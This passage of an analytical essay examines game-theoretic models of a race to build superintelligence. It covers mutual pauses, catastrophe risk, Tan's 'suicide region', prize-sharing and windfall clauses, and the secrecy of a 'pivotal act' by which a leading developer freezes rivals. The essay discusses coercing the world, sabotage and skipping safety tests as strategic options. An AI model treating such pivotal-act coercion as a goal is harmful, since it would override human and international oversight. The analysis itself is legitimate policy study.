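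An executor that plans a one-sided freeze pushes W towards 1, because the state that lost the race would also lose its AI for as long as the freeze lasted. A ceiling would keep W lower. If C is 1, two states that might otherwise both pause, with no risk of catastrophe, could both race because they expect a one-sided freeze, which would raise the risk to 15 per cent.

The winner gets 1 in this model however much the loser receives, but the result does not depend on this assumption. If W is 1 and the winner has to hand over 15 per cent of its prize, a mutual pause is still just stable between level states with C at 1, because pausing against a rival that pauses is worth 0.50 and racing about 0.495. A pause would be easier still if the states were less sure that they could build superintelligence. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8, because racing then improves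 a state's chances less.

The model leaves out a lot. It gives each state only one decision, although states could keep changing course. Roussel and colleagues also expect that additional players would make a pause harder. The model treats a pause as a safer route to the same prize, but a halt lasting decades would delay that prize so long that the leader, at least, might value it much less. The model also assumes that the contest ends when one state builds superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation, but it fits a pivotal act, which stops the loser from finishing its own system.

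Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions of C are rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These show growing concern but cannot show whether a government puts C at 0.5 or 5, or what it thinks it would lose by coming second.

### When fear of catastrophe stops working

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic about a race that has already begun, arguing that rational states can choose to deploy an AGI even though they expect to lose by it. A misaligned AGI would ruin the state that came second as surely as the state that built it, so the cost of catastrophe is the same whether a state leads or follows, and doesn't affect its decision whether to wait. Tan calls the conditions under which states do this a "suicide region", which grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

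This seems to contradict the other model, where a larger C leads to restraint, but the results differ mainly because the rival behaves differently. In the example with level states, the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent if both race, about 12 per cent if one does and zero if neither does. Pausing therefore lowers the risk by less than three percentage points if the rival races, but eliminates it if the rival also pauses. Tan assumes that the rival is already accelerating and that the loser gets almost nothing, so a state has little reason to hold back.

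Tan proposes two remedies. Private liability would make a developer pay for an unsafe deployment, and prize-sharing would give the loser part of the winner's gains, for instance through a windfall clause, an advance promise to share extraordinary profits. An executor could escape both, since no court could collect from a party that no government could resist. Rivals' behavior during the race depends on how much they *expect* to receive, and they would heavily discount a promise that nobody could enforce.

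*Superintelligence Strategy* discusses a similar problem within countries, where a government that shares out the wealth from AI can later withhold it. The paper suggests giving each citizen a key to a portion of computing power that only that citizen can activate or lease. The equivalent between states would be chips that the executor could not melt or switch off. Rivals would trust such a share, but they might also use it to build the AI that the freeze was supposed to prevent. The executor would have to find a share large enough to reassure its rivals but too small to let them break the freeze.

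### Whose share matters for safety

Dividing the gains from a freeze unequally makes the race more dangerous when the parties who expect to lose can act to prevent it. A laboratory in second place can skip safety tests to catch up, and a state with good hackers can sabotage the leader. A fairer freeze would reduce these dangers, provided such parties believe, before the race is over, that the terms will be honored.

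Most people have no way to speed up the race, however badly a freeze would treat them. Neither a translator who is losing work to AI nor a country without data centres can do so. A leader could calm the race by sharing its gains with only China and two or three companies, leaving everyone else with nothing. The safety argument gives the leader no reason to share more widely, so everyone else's claim to a share rests on fairness alone.

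### Secrecy and speed

A developer might try to avoid this problem by keeping its plan secret, since rivals cannot react to a plan they don't know about. This could work for a small team over a short period. But Critch expects departing staff to reveal such plans, and people have discussed pivotal acts in public for years. Even without a leak, any government that saw a laboratory pull far ahead could suspect it of planning a pivotal act.

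Secrecy about progress can make a race either safer or more dangerous. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that states would find it easier to pause if they were less sure who was ahead, and earlier work on AI races found that knowing too much about a rival's progress can increase the danger. But deterrence requires visibility, because a state that cannot see what its rival is building may assume the worst and attack.

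The objection is weaker if the leader can go from an ordinary lead to a completed act before anyone else can respond, because rivals would then have no time to cut corners or launch an attack. But they could still have anticipated a sudden finish years earlier and raced because of it. Being slightly behind is more frightening when everyone expects the race to end quickly.

The objection is weakest against a developer that makes no such plan until its AI is ready, because its rivals would have had no plan to fear. But that developer would have only a few weeks or months to work out how to coerce the whole world, and Bensinger thinks disaster is much more likely if people rush into a pivotal act at the last minute than if they have spent decades discussing it.
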